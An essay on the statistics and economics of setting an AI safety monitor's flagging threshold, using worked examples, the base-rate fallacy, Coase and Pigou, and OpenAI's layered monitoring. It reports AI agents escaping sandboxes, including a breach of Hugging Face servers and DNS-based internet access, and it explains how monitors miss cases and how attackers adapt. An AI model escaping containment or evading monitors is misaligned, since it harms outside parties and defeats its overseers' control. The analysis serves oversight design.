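# Who sets the flagging threshold and false-positive budget of an AI safety monitor

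## What a monitor's threshold, alarm budget and escalation rule do

An AI safety monitor is an automated system that scores the actions, reasoning or conversations of an AI system or its users and flags the suspicious ones. Some monitors look for people who misuse a chatbot, for example to plan an attack. Others check the AI itself, such as a coding agent that might leave the closed environment its developer runs it in. The operator is the company that runs the monitor, usually the AI's developer or deployer.

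No monitor separates harmful from harmless cases perfectly, so somebody has to set a threshold for how suspicious a case must look before the monitor flags it. A lower threshold flags more harmless cases, which takes up the operator's review time and irritates customers. A higher one lets more harmful cases through, and much of that harm can fall on people who have no dealings with the operator. Who sets the threshold matters because the two kinds of error can affect different people. Operators could choose it themselves, with or without having to pay for the harm they miss, or a regulator, a contract or an independent body could fix it.

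### From activity to action

A monitor first computes a score for a piece of activity, such as a message, a whole conversation or one step of an agent's work. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested one simple design, in which a second model called Llama Guard reads the conversation after each turn and outputs a probability that the text is safe. The monitor raises an alarm at the first turn where that probability drops below a cutoff. The alarm can then stop the AI's output or send the case to a stronger checking model or a human reviewer. Low scores indicate unsafe text in this design, but everything below follows the more common convention, in which higher scores are more suspicious.

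Between the activity and the response somebody has to choose four settings:

- Coverage is the share of activity on which the monitor runs at all.
- The flagging threshold is the score above which the monitor flags a case.
- The audit budget is the number or share of cases that people, or costlier automated systems, can review.
- The escalation rule says what happens after a flag: who looks, how fast, and when to block, pause or report.

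A bad choice of any other setting can make a monitor's threshold irrelevant. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and got into servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), so no threshold would have helped.

Escalation rules matter just as much, and the most important part of them is the default. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI now halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the process instead kept running until staff confirmed that the alert was true, the same threshold would give much weaker protection whenever reviewers were slow or unsure.

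### Two error rates and the curve that links them

A monitor can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless case that it flags. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful case that it does not flag. Two rates measure how well it does:

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags.
- The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags.

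The detection rate has several names in the literature. Schirmer and colleagues use the statistical term "power", and others use "recall". *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test suite for monitors built on language models, instead reports the miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, so neither measures how common harm is. The base rate measures that, as the share of all cases that are harmful.

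Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, because more cases that should be flagged, and more that should not, then score above it. Each threshold therefore gives one pair of rates, called the operating point. Plotting these pairs for every possible threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An operator with a false-positive budget, meaning the highest false-positive rate it will accept, lowers the threshold until it reaches that rate, which determines the detection rate.

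Changing the threshold only trades missed cases against false positives. To catch more at the same false-positive rate, the operator needs better scores, which usually cost more money. Schirmer and colleagues measured this on a mathematics test, where the "harmful" cases were wrong solutions from a small language model. They scored the solutions first with a separate checking model, then with the small model's own confidence in each word it wrote, which costs almost nothing to collect. At a false-positive rate of around 30%, the checking model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the confidence scores caught about half. Two operators with the same false-positive budget could therefore differ that much in what they catch.

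Their paper also shows how an operator gets from a budget to a threshold. Write ε for the highest acceptable false-positive rate. The operator collects *n* cases that it knows to be harmless, from the same kind of traffic that the monitor will meet in use, and picks the lowest threshold *t* for which

n/(n+1) × (share of the n cases that score above t) + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε.

This keeps the false-positive rate at or below ε on average over the samples the operator might have collected. A stricter variant keeps it there with high probability, but requires a more cautious threshold and, typically, a larger sample. The term 1/(n+1) sets a minimum sample size, which is 99 harmless cases for a budget of 1% and more than 5,500 for a budget of 0.018%. The formula doesn't use harmful cases, so an operator can satisfy it without knowing the monitor's detection rate.

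### One million interactions a day

In a made-up example, an operator's AI handles one million interactions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor scores all of them. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless interactions and 3 for harmful ones.

This is a good monitor. It scores a randomly chosen harmful interaction above a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time.

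The number of false alarms at a given threshold is the area of the harmless curve above it times 999,990, and the number of catches is the area of the harmful curve above it times 10. At a threshold of 3.04, a harmless score exceeds the threshold with probability 0.00118, which gives about 1,180 false alarms. The threshold is only 0.04 above the mean harmful score, so a harmful score exceeds it with probability 0.484 and the monitor catches 4.8 of the 10 on an average day.

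| Flagging threshold | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Harmful cases caught, of 10 | Flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.27 | 1.16% | 11,600 | 7.7 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 3.04 | 0.118% | 1,180 | 4.8 | 1 in 245 |
| 3.57 | 0.018% | 180 | 2.8 | 1 in 64 |

The best row depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, and on who is harmed. But the last column looks bad in every row. Even at the strictest threshold, where the monitor misses seven in ten harmful cases, 63 of every 64 flags are false.

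The reason is the base rate. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds that a flag is true:

odds that a flag is true = (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate) × (harmful cases ÷ harmless cases).

At a threshold of 3.57, a flag is strong evidence of harm, because the first bracket multiplies the odds by about 1,600. But the second bracket, the odds of harm before the flag, is only about 1 in 100,000, so the odds after a flag are still about 63 to 1 against harm. To make half of all flags true, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 5.08, where the monitor would catch under 2% of harmful cases, or roughly one every five days.

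People judging by intuition tend to ignore the second bracket, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. That bracket also makes accuracy a useless measure here, because a monitor that never flags anything classifies 99.999% of interactions correctly, a higher accuracy than any row of the table.

Security engineers faced this problem long before AI monitors existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, and assumes that about 20 of them come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be true. The paper concludes that the false-positive rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does.

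Published results for AI monitors can look much better than this, in large part because of the base rate. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of monitors for misbehaving agents, reports that its best monitor had a detection rate of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, and that 60% of its flags were true. But 8.1% of the test cases were harmful. On the million interactions above, a monitor with the same detection and false-positive rates would raise about 56,000 false alarms a day, and roughly one flag in 5,900 would be true.

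The numbers in this example are invented, and it uses normal curves for convenience. Real scores are least likely to follow such a curve far out in the tail of the harmless scores, where strict thresholds sit. The odds equation doesn't need this assumption and holds for any monitor. The finding that nearly every flag is false depends mainly on the assumed base rate of 10 harmful cases in a million. With 100 harmful cases a day, about one flag in seven would be true at the strictest threshold, and with 1,000 a majority would be. The finding therefore applies to rare harms and may well not hold for common kinds of misuse.

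### What happens when the flags meet the reviewers

The audit budget limits how many flagged cases people can review. Suppose the operator can review 200 cases a day. At a threshold of 3.57, its reviewers can check every flag. At 2.27, they face about 11,600 flags a day. If they pick 200 at random, they will find a harmful case about once a week, although the monitor flags nearly eight a day. If they start with the highest scores, they will find about 2.9 a day, almost exactly as many as at 3.57. In that case the budget sets the effective threshold, even though the software's threshold is 2.27.

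Reducing coverage lowers the number of harmful cases caught, much as raising the threshold does. If the monitor runs at a threshold of 2.27 on only 60% of traffic, and the harmful cases are spread evenly, it catches about 4.6 of the 10. That is slightly fewer than it catches at a threshold of 3.04 on all traffic, and it produces nearly six times as many false alarms.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise a harmful case when they see one, which is optimistic. In laboratory searches modelled on airport baggage screening, people made errors 7% of the time when half the images held a target, and 30% of the time when under 1% did. The size of the effect may be different for reviewers, who read transcripts rather than search X-ray images for knives. Axelsson raised a related concern, that people who see mostly false alarms soon stop taking any alarm seriously. He had no experiments from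 computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that operators lose trust in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. At the strictest threshold in the example, more than 98% of warnings are false.

### Who sees false alarms and who sees misses

The operator routinely sees false alarms, because its own staff or software reviews the flags and decides whether each one was correct. But a missed case is among the roughly 999,000 interactions that nobody reviewed, so the operator learns of it only if something goes visibly wrong.

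In medicine, the same problem is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart disease, cites work from 1983 to explain that when doctors give the definitive test only to patients they already suspect of having a disease, they can misjudge the accuracy of the first test. Similarly, if a monitor's operator counts harmful cases only among the flags, it can calculate what share of flags are correct but not the monitor's detection rate, because it hasn't counted the harmful cases that weren't flagged.

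The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses a second model to review a random 5% of the activity that its first layer of screening passes. When harm is rare, finding each missed case takes many reviews. In the example, at the strictest threshold, a 5% sample adds 50,000 reviews a day and finds a missed case about once every three days.

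False alarms also affect users, when the AI refuses a harmless request or the operator suspends an account. For customers, the businesses that build products on the operator's AI, a false alarm interrupts a service they pay for. Both groups can complain, and customers can leave. A miss can also harm either group, for example when an agent leaks a customer's data.

Third parties, such as the victim of a fraud that somebody planned with a chatbot, are affected almost only by the monitor's misses. They may not know that an AI was involved, let alone that a monitor scored the conversation at 2.9 when the threshold was 3.04. They therefore have little reason to complain about the threshold, and because they aren't customers, they can't switch to another provider.

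Regulators, insurers and auditors don't see either kind of error first-hand. A regulator learns of misses from incident reports and the press, and of false alarms mostly from operators and customers who object to them. An insurer learns of misses through claims, which come late and cover only harm that somebody traced to a policyholder. An auditor sees the records the operator shares, and can also plant its own harmful-looking test cases and count how many the monitor flags. This gives a direct estimate of the detection rate, at least for the kinds of harm the auditor thought to test.

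## Why the best threshold depends on who pays for misses

To choose among the three thresholds in the example, someone has to put a price on each kind of error. Suppose a false alarm costs $50 in reviewing time and trouble for the user, and a miss costs $500,000 in harm to the victims. These prices, like the rest of the example, are invented. Different prices would change every threshold below, but an operator who pays only part of one price would still choose a different threshold from someone who pays both in full.

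### The threshold that minimises total cost

Start with a single interaction. Flagging it costs $50 if it is harmless, and letting it through costs $500,000 if it is harmful. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing and that a flag prevents the harm entirely. Flagging is then the cheaper choice whenever

probability of harm × $500,000 > probability of no harm × $50,

which means whenever the odds of harm are better than 1 to 10,000.

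The monitor outputs a score and not odds, so the operator has to convert one into the other. The earlier odds equation also works for a single score, with the likelihood ratio in place of detection rate ÷ false-positive rate:

odds of harm = likelihood ratio × (share harmful ÷ share harmless).

The likelihood ratio is the number of times more common that score is among harmful interactions than among harmless ones. Combining the two lines gives the rule:

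flag when likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm × share harmless) ÷ (cost of a miss × share harmful).

In the example, the right-hand side is (50 × 999,990) ÷ (500,000 × 10), which is almost exactly 10. For the two bell curves, the likelihood ratio at score *s* is e^(3s − 4.5). It reaches 10 at s = (ln 10 + 4.5) ÷ 3, or about 2.27, where the monitor catches 77% of harmful interactions.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits this rule to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox on detecting electronic signals. The 2000 paper's version also counts the benefits of correct decisions, which this example sets to zero. The right-hand side of the rule is the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point, as *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) notes. A slope of 10 means that accepting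 another 0.1 percentage points of false positives raises the detection rate by one percentage point. In the example, that is 1,000 more false alarms a day, costing $50,000, and one more catch every ten days, which saves an average of $50,000 a day. Lowering the threshold any further would cost more than it saves.

A miss here is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which lowers the best threshold, but there are 100,000 harmless interactions for each harmful one, which raises it. *Better Decisions through Science* (2000), by the same three authors, describes this problem for cracked aircraft wings. A missed crack can kill everyone on board and a false alarm only grounds a plane, but cracks are so rare that a lenient threshold produces an unworkable number of false alarms.

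An operator that can't put a price on a miss can set a false-positive budget instead, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. According to *Gravitational-Wave Data Analysis. Formalism and Sample Applications* (2007), this leads to the same kind of test, a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, and only the calculation of the cutoff differs. So every budget implies a price for a miss, even if nobody has worked it out. In the example, if a false alarm costs $50, a 1% budget is right only if a miss costs about $420,000, and a 0.1% budget is right only if a miss costs about $42,000.

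People who set a false-positive budget may not know how it implicitly weighs misses against false alarms. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, writes that health care decision makers are often unable or reluctant to reveal how they weigh benefits against harms, or are unaware of it. He adds that it is often unclear whether their trade-off matches the values of the people affected. Research on AI monitors has a similar gap. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes a budget version and a cost version of the operator's problem, but uses the budget version and doesn't measure the costs of false reviews or blocks. Schirmer and colleagues define the risks of both missed detections and false alarms, but leave their experiments on misses to an appendix.

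### When the operator pays for only part of a miss

Suppose the operator pays the full $50 for each false alarm but only a share of the $500,000 for each miss, because most of the harm falls on strangers. It applies the same rule, but with a smaller miss cost in the denominator. If it pays 10%, a miss costs it $50,000, and flagging is worthwhile only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 100. If it pays 2%, a miss costs it $10,000, and the ratio must exceed 500. Each tenfold cut in the operator's share raises the threshold by ln 10 ÷ 3, or about 0.77.

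| Operator's share of the miss cost | Threshold it picks | Harmful cases caught | Total daily cost to everyone | Daily cost to an operator with a 2% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.27 | 77% | $1.74 million | $603,000 |
| 10% | 3.04 | 48% | $2.64 million | $111,000 |
| 2% | 3.57 | 28% | $3.59 million | $80,000 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. In the first row, false alarms cost $580,000 a day and misses cost $1.16 million. An operator with a 2% share of the cost of misses pays the full cost of false alarms but only $23,000 for misses. Moving to the third row cuts its bill by $523,000 a day but increases the harm to other people by almost $2.4 million.

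The operator in the third row needn't be careless or dishonest to set its threshold too high. It has calculated correctly from the costs it faces, and a lower threshold would lose it money. More skill at choosing thresholds wouldn't help, because those costs don't include the full cost of misses.

An outsider would also have trouble recognising the distortion from the threshold alone. Costs and base rates affect the solution only through their product, so different combinations with the same ratio give the same solution (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010). An operator that bears a tenth of the cost of a miss therefore sets the same threshold as one that bears all of it and believes harm is ten times rarer. If a critic accuses the operator of ignoring victims, it can reply that harmful cases are very uncommon, and the threshold is consistent with either explanation.

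### When users pay for the false alarms

An operator can just as easily have a reason to flag too much. A false alarm can block somebody's work, let a stranger read a private conversation or, if the operator reports the user, send the police to the user's home. The operator may suffer none of these harms, but the press, politicians or a court may hold it responsible for any harmful case it misses.

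Suppose a false alarm costs the operator $5 for an automated check and costs users the other $45, while the operator bears the full cost of a miss. Flagging is now worthwhile for the operator whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1, so the operator lowers the threshold to 1.50. The monitor then catches 93% of harmful interactions but raises about 66,800 false alarms a day, or one for every 15 harmless interactions. The total cost to everyone is $3.67 million a day, slightly more than in the worst row of the table above. Compared with the best threshold, the monitor catches 1.7 more harmful cases a day, and each extra catch prevents $500,000 of harm but adds about $1.7 million in false-alarm costs.

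Blaming the operator too much for misses has the same effect as making false alarms cheap for it. If an operator paid the full $50 for each false alarm but lost $5 million in lawsuits and business over a $500,000 harm, it would also choose 1.50. The threshold it chooses depends on its share of the false-alarm cost divided by its share of the miss cost. An operator that paid 10% of both would choose 2.27, the best threshold for everyone, but would have too little reason to spend money on a better monitor.

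With these numbers, over-flagging can cost more than under-flagging. At worst, an operator that under-flags catches nothing, which costs $5 million a day. But if an operator paid only $1 of the $50 cost of each false alarm, it would set its threshold at about 0.96, and the total cost to everyone would be $8.5 million a day, more than with no monitor. This result depends on harm being rare and on each false alarm costing $50 however many there are.

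A threshold that suits one use can be wrong for another if false alarms affect different people. According to Swets and colleagues, the makers or regulators of HIV blood tests originally set the thresholds to screen donated blood, where a false alarm wasted a pint. Clinics later used the same thresholds to diagnose patients, where a false alarm meant fear and further testing for the person tested. An AI operator could repeat this mistake by reusing a threshold designed for silent logging to suspend accounts.

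Security agencies face a version of the problem in which false positives harm the person flagged. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes the use of predictive scores to pick airline passengers for extra screening or to put people on no-fly lists. A harmless person who scores just above the cutoff may miss the flight, and that loss need not appear in the agency's budget.

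In psychiatry, clinicians can also be blamed for misses. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* recounts that danger to others became a central ground for involuntary hospitalisation in the 1960s, and that clinicians first faced liability in the 1970s for negligently failing to predict a patient's violence. Because a miss could get the clinician sued while a false alarm could take away the patient's freedom, clinicians had a reason to over-predict violence, though this doesn't establish that they did. The paper also reports that, in the most sophisticated study of unaided predictions, clinicians did modestly better than chance for male patients and no better than chance for female ones. When predictions are no better than chance, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every patient, and the incentives alone determine whether the clinician does better to flag everyone or no one.

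An AI operator could therefore flag too little or too much, and the direction could differ by type of harm. It may under-flag small frauds that nobody traces to its product and over-flag talk of violence, where a single miss could make the news. The arithmetic gives the direction only when the operator's shares of the harm from misses and false positives are known, so finding out how operators behave in practice requires evidence.

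### Externalities and moral hazard

Economists call a cost that falls on somebody outside a transaction an externality. In the classic account, *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou considers a person A who provides a paid service to B and incidentally helps or harms others, when those who benefit can't be made to pay and those who are harmed can't be compensated. A's private return then differs from the return to society, so self-interest leads A to do too much or too little. For a monitor, A is the operator, B is the paying customer and the others include the fraud victim from the earlier example. Flagging more cases protects that victim, who pays nothing for it, so the operator flags too few. If false alarms harm users who can't claim compensation, the operator flags too many.

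The remedy usually associated with Pigou is to charge the operator, through damages or fines, for the cost it doesn't bear. The amount matters because charging more than the harm of a miss would push the threshold below 2.27. Pigou describes a similar distortion in farm leases, where a departing tenant who is repaid what an improvement cost, rather than what it added to the land, gets a private return higher than the social one.

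In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase objected to treating one side as the source of the harm. If a rancher's cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops, protecting the farmer harms the rancher, so Coase argued for avoiding the more serious harm, whoever causes it. Setting a flagging threshold involves a similar trade-off, because protecting fraud victims means more false alarms for harmless users.

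Coase then argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the legal rule wouldn't affect how many cattle the rancher kept. Suppose a third steer would destroy $3 of the farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it costs him the $3 he turns down. Either way, he keeps it only if it earns him more than $3 above his other costs.

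A similar bargain is possible in theory in the monitor example. The operator with a 2% share would need at least $523,000 a day to lower its threshold from 3.57 to 2.27, and potential victims would gain almost $2.4 million a day. Any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off. But the farmer can see the cattle, whereas people who might become victims of a chatbot-assisted fraud next month don't yet know who they are. They would have to find one another, learn the threshold and agree on how to split the payment. Coase's result assumes there are no such obstacles to bargaining, so the legal rule probably affects the threshold in this case.

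Coase's argument is still useful in practice, because the operator may not be the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. In his example, a fence costs $9 a year, so it would make no sense for the farmer or the rancher to pay more than that to keep the cattle away. Similarly, if a bank could stop the same frauds with a simple check on transfers, lowering the monitor's threshold to catch them might cost more.

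Moral hazard, a related problem with a different cause, arises when someone shares a risk with others and can affect it through actions they can't see, as when an insured driver takes less care. A passage in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (Arrow, 1963) brought the idea into modern economics, and *From neoclassical theory to mainstream modeling* describes it as peripheral to that paper. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gave the problem a general form and listed delegated decisions, insurance and employment among its common settings.

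A customer or regulator that leaves the threshold to the operator has delegated a decision. *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* (Shavell, 1979) separates the case where the party who delegates sees only the outcome from the case where it also has some information about what the other party did. A customer who sees only outcomes learns little about the threshold. If one miss in 100 became public, people would learn of about 8 cases a year at a threshold of 2.27 and about 26 at 3.57. But an operator that used 2.27 and had three times as much harmful traffic would also produce about 26 public cases.

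The two problems call for different information. If the operator paid for every miss, nobody else would need to see the threshold. Otherwise, somebody has to observe the threshold or the detection rate before they can make a contract about it. Ross Anderson, a security engineer who helped found the economics of information security, summarized the combined difficulty in *The Threat*, writing that "when Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure, things break."

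### What the simple model leaves out

In this model, an operator that paid nothing for misses would have no reason to run a monitor. Reputation is one likely reason that operators do run them. If one miss in 100 became public and each public miss cost the operator $5 million in lost business, the average miss would cost it $50,000. That is a 10% share even without a lawsuit, and it would bring the threshold to 3.04. But reputation only adds a cost for harms that somebody notices and traces to the operator. Customers who tire of false alarms also damage the operator's reputation, which pushes the threshold the other way.

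When a monitor misses an AI agent deleting the operator's own code or leaking its trade secrets, the operator bears almost all of the damage, so its interests largely match everyone else's. They match less when an agent breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. An operator might therefore have good reason to use a lenient threshold for harm to its own systems and a strict one for harm to outsiders.

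The model also assumes the base rate is known. *Fundamental Laws of Binary Classification* (2022) says that the costs and base rates in this formula are frequently "educated guesses". A tenfold error in the base rate moves the threshold by 0.77, as much as a tenfold change in the operator's share. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a strict threshold, because the expected cost depends on the average of the plausible base rates. An operator that thinks 1 and 100 harmful cases a day are equally likely should plan for about 50. If it bears both costs in full, it would then set its threshold at about 1.73.

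A more worrying error is to assume that the monitor catches every harmful case. In the example, the operator with a 2% share of responsibility for misses catches 2.8 harmful cases a day at its chosen threshold. If it concluded that there were only 2.8, it would raise the threshold to about 3.99, catch 1.6, lower its estimate again and eventually settle near 4.43, where it would catch fewer than 8% of harmful cases. The same mistake would do far less damage to an operator with full responsibility for misses, whose catch rate would fall only from 77% to 74%.

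When the number of reviewers is fixed, the costs affect the decision to hire rather than the choice of threshold. In the earlier example, the limit of 200 reviews a day sets the effective threshold, so raising the operator's share of the miss cost changes nothing until the operator hires more reviewers. One more review would cost $50 and prevent about $2,300 of expected harm, so someone who paid both costs would hire at once. An operator that pays 2% of the miss cost would save only about $46 from that review, less than the review costs, so it would not hire.

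An operator may not get the operating point it chooses, although this section has so far assumed that it does. Gao tested monitors that read an AI agent's internal activations to predict whether it would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Two thresholds designed for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Another monitor, at a threshold designed for 5%, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe, although overall it was good at ranking unsafe attempts above safe ones. The test was harsher than ordinary use because it gave the agent ten attempts at each case, and Gao considers the number of unsafe cases too small for firm conclusions. Still, an operator with perfectly aligned incentives could miss its target by this much.

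Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Gao calculates that if a monitor makes ten independent checks during a harmless task and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. Before using the formula, the operator therefore has to decide whether the $50 applies to each check or to each task.

Attackers can also adapt to the monitor. Suppose they rephrase their requests and lower the average score of harmful requests from 3 to 2. If the thresholds don't change, the share caught falls from 77% to 39% at a threshold of 2.27, and from 28% to 6% at 3.57. If each operator then resets its threshold to suit its own costs, the gap between the thresholds widens. An operator that pays for all of its misses would move to 2.15 and catch 44%. For an operator that pays a 2% share, most flags would no longer be worth their cost, so it would raise its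 threshold to 4.11 and catch under 2%. Attackers may also learn the threshold by trial and error if they can tell when they have been flagged, and some may move to whichever operator flags least. An operator that drives attackers away has fewer misses of its own but shifts the harm to other operators, so even one that pays for all of its own misses could set its threshold too low from everyone else's point of view.

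## The case for letting operators set the threshold

Even if an operator bears only part of the harm from misses, it may know more about its monitor than anyone who could overrule it. It sees the traffic, hears from users when a false alarm interrupts their work, and can change a setting within days. It can also keep its settings from people who want to evade them. OpenAI practises operator control more than it argues for it, since its posts mostly describe what its monitors do. In remarks quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company says that every developer should monitor its own most capable models, but not how much that monitoring must catch.

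### What the operator sees

Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, that "unknown unknowns" inevitably arise once a model receives the full range of real requests, however much it was tested beforehand. Her method uses a reasoning model to examine how users respond, in order to detect and diagnose what the AI did wrong. A user's angry correction is evidence of a miss, and the operator already has the conversation that contains it.

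OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for long periods revealed failures that existing tests hadn't captured. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model's trained persistence extended to trying to escape its closed environment when it reached the limits of that environment. One case occurred while it was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the agent's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. If an outside body had tuned the threshold on the old tests, it would not have accounted for these failures.

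Tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI had expected the reverse, if anything. A threshold tuned on test cases could therefore be too high or too low for real traffic. But the models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so good tests would still give an outsider some information about real use.

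Knowing more about the traffic doesn't change which consequences the operator bears, though. Local knowledge is a better reason to use the operator's data than to let the operator decide alone.

### OpenAI's layered monitor

In March 2026 OpenAI described a fairly simple monitor for the coding agents its own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a single model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session after it ended and sent suspicious cases to people. AiNews adds that the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did) and flagged every incident employees had reported, as well as others they hadn't. Catching every reported incident is a weak test, because employees report only what they notice.

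The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in evaluations that no such monitor covered, and OpenAI then rebuilt the system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a first version. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out four automated layers followed by a human response. Diario TI and NDTV Profit describe the layers as follows:

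- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag.
- Layer 1 is a reviewer model, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised action or attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
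- Layer 2 is an investigating agent, which can read the full history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need a response, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
- Layer 3, for sensitive workloads, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

Layering makes a lenient first threshold practical. Suppose that, of the earlier example's million interactions a day, 10 of them harmful, the probes flag 95% of the harmful ones and 10% of the rest. With the random sample added, the reviewer model reads about 145,000 interactions. If it escalates 80% of the harmful cases it reads and 1% of the harmless ones, the investigating agent receives about 1,460. If that agent escalates 90% of the harmful cases and 1% of the harmless ones, people get about 21 alerts a day, of which 7 are true.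 The single monitor in the earlier example, at its strictest threshold, sent people 180 false alarms a day and caught 2.8 harmful cases.

These rates are invented and probably too optimistic, since the reviewer may well wrongly flag the same harmless cases as the probes. They also show that the first threshold is a poor guide to how the whole system performs, because the probes catch 95% of harmful cases but only 69% reach a person.

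The random 5% helps OpenAI find out what the probes miss. According to Diario TI, the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. In the single-monitor example, a month of flags at the strictest threshold contains about 85 harmful cases, and a 5% sample of the unflagged traffic would contain about 11 more. Each of those 11 represents 20 cases in the unflagged traffic, so the operator would estimate 220 misses and a detection rate of 28%. Because the sample contains so few harmful cases, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from roughly 18% to 44%, and the estimate is too high if the reviewer overlooks some harmful cases in the sample. Still, the sample would show the operator that the flagged cases are only part of the total.

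NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs (training the most advanced models by reward) and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored, though the share varied widely between workloads. A representative quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* said the company would meet higher safety standards even where this slowed its development. An operator that cared only about avoiding false alarms would be unlikely to devote that much computing power to monitoring.

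But the company that pays the 20% can also cut it by shrinking the random sample or switching to a cheaper reviewer model. It would see the saving at once but might never discover the extra misses. Diario TI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on the related models Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. OpenAI didn't publish the detection rates, so outsiders can't work out how much detection the company gets for the 20%.

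### The 30-minute rule

When the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the activity to continue. Suppose 100 top-priority flags arrive, of which 10 are true. In half an hour, the staff clear 60 of the false ones, confirm 4 of the true ones and remain unsure about the other 36. Under OpenAI's rule, they pause the 40 activities they haven't cleared, including all 10 harmful ones and 30 harmless ones. Under the opposite default, where an activity continues until somebody proves the flag true, they pause 4 and let 6 harmful ones continue. With these invented numbers, pausing the unresolved cases is worthwhile if letting a harmful activity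 continue does more than five times as much harm as an unnecessary pause.

The rule also changes who is affected by slow reviewing. If unresolved activities continue, a shortage of reviewers harms the people affected by missed cases, but if the activities stop, it delays OpenAI's research. That delay gives the company a reason to hire reviewers that the operator with a 2% share lacked. It also tempts the company to give fewer alerts top priority, and OpenAI decides what counts as a critical boundary.

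In September 2026, a model in a training run used DNS queries, the look-ups that turn website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. Business Today reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models while it strengthened its controls. The Tribune reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

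This is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of the July attack, in which the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI designed the new system knowing what had happened in July, whereas the September escape was new. However, a single catch can't give a detection rate, which also depends on how many escapes went unflagged. Both accounts also come from OpenAI, which has an interest in how its monitor is judged.

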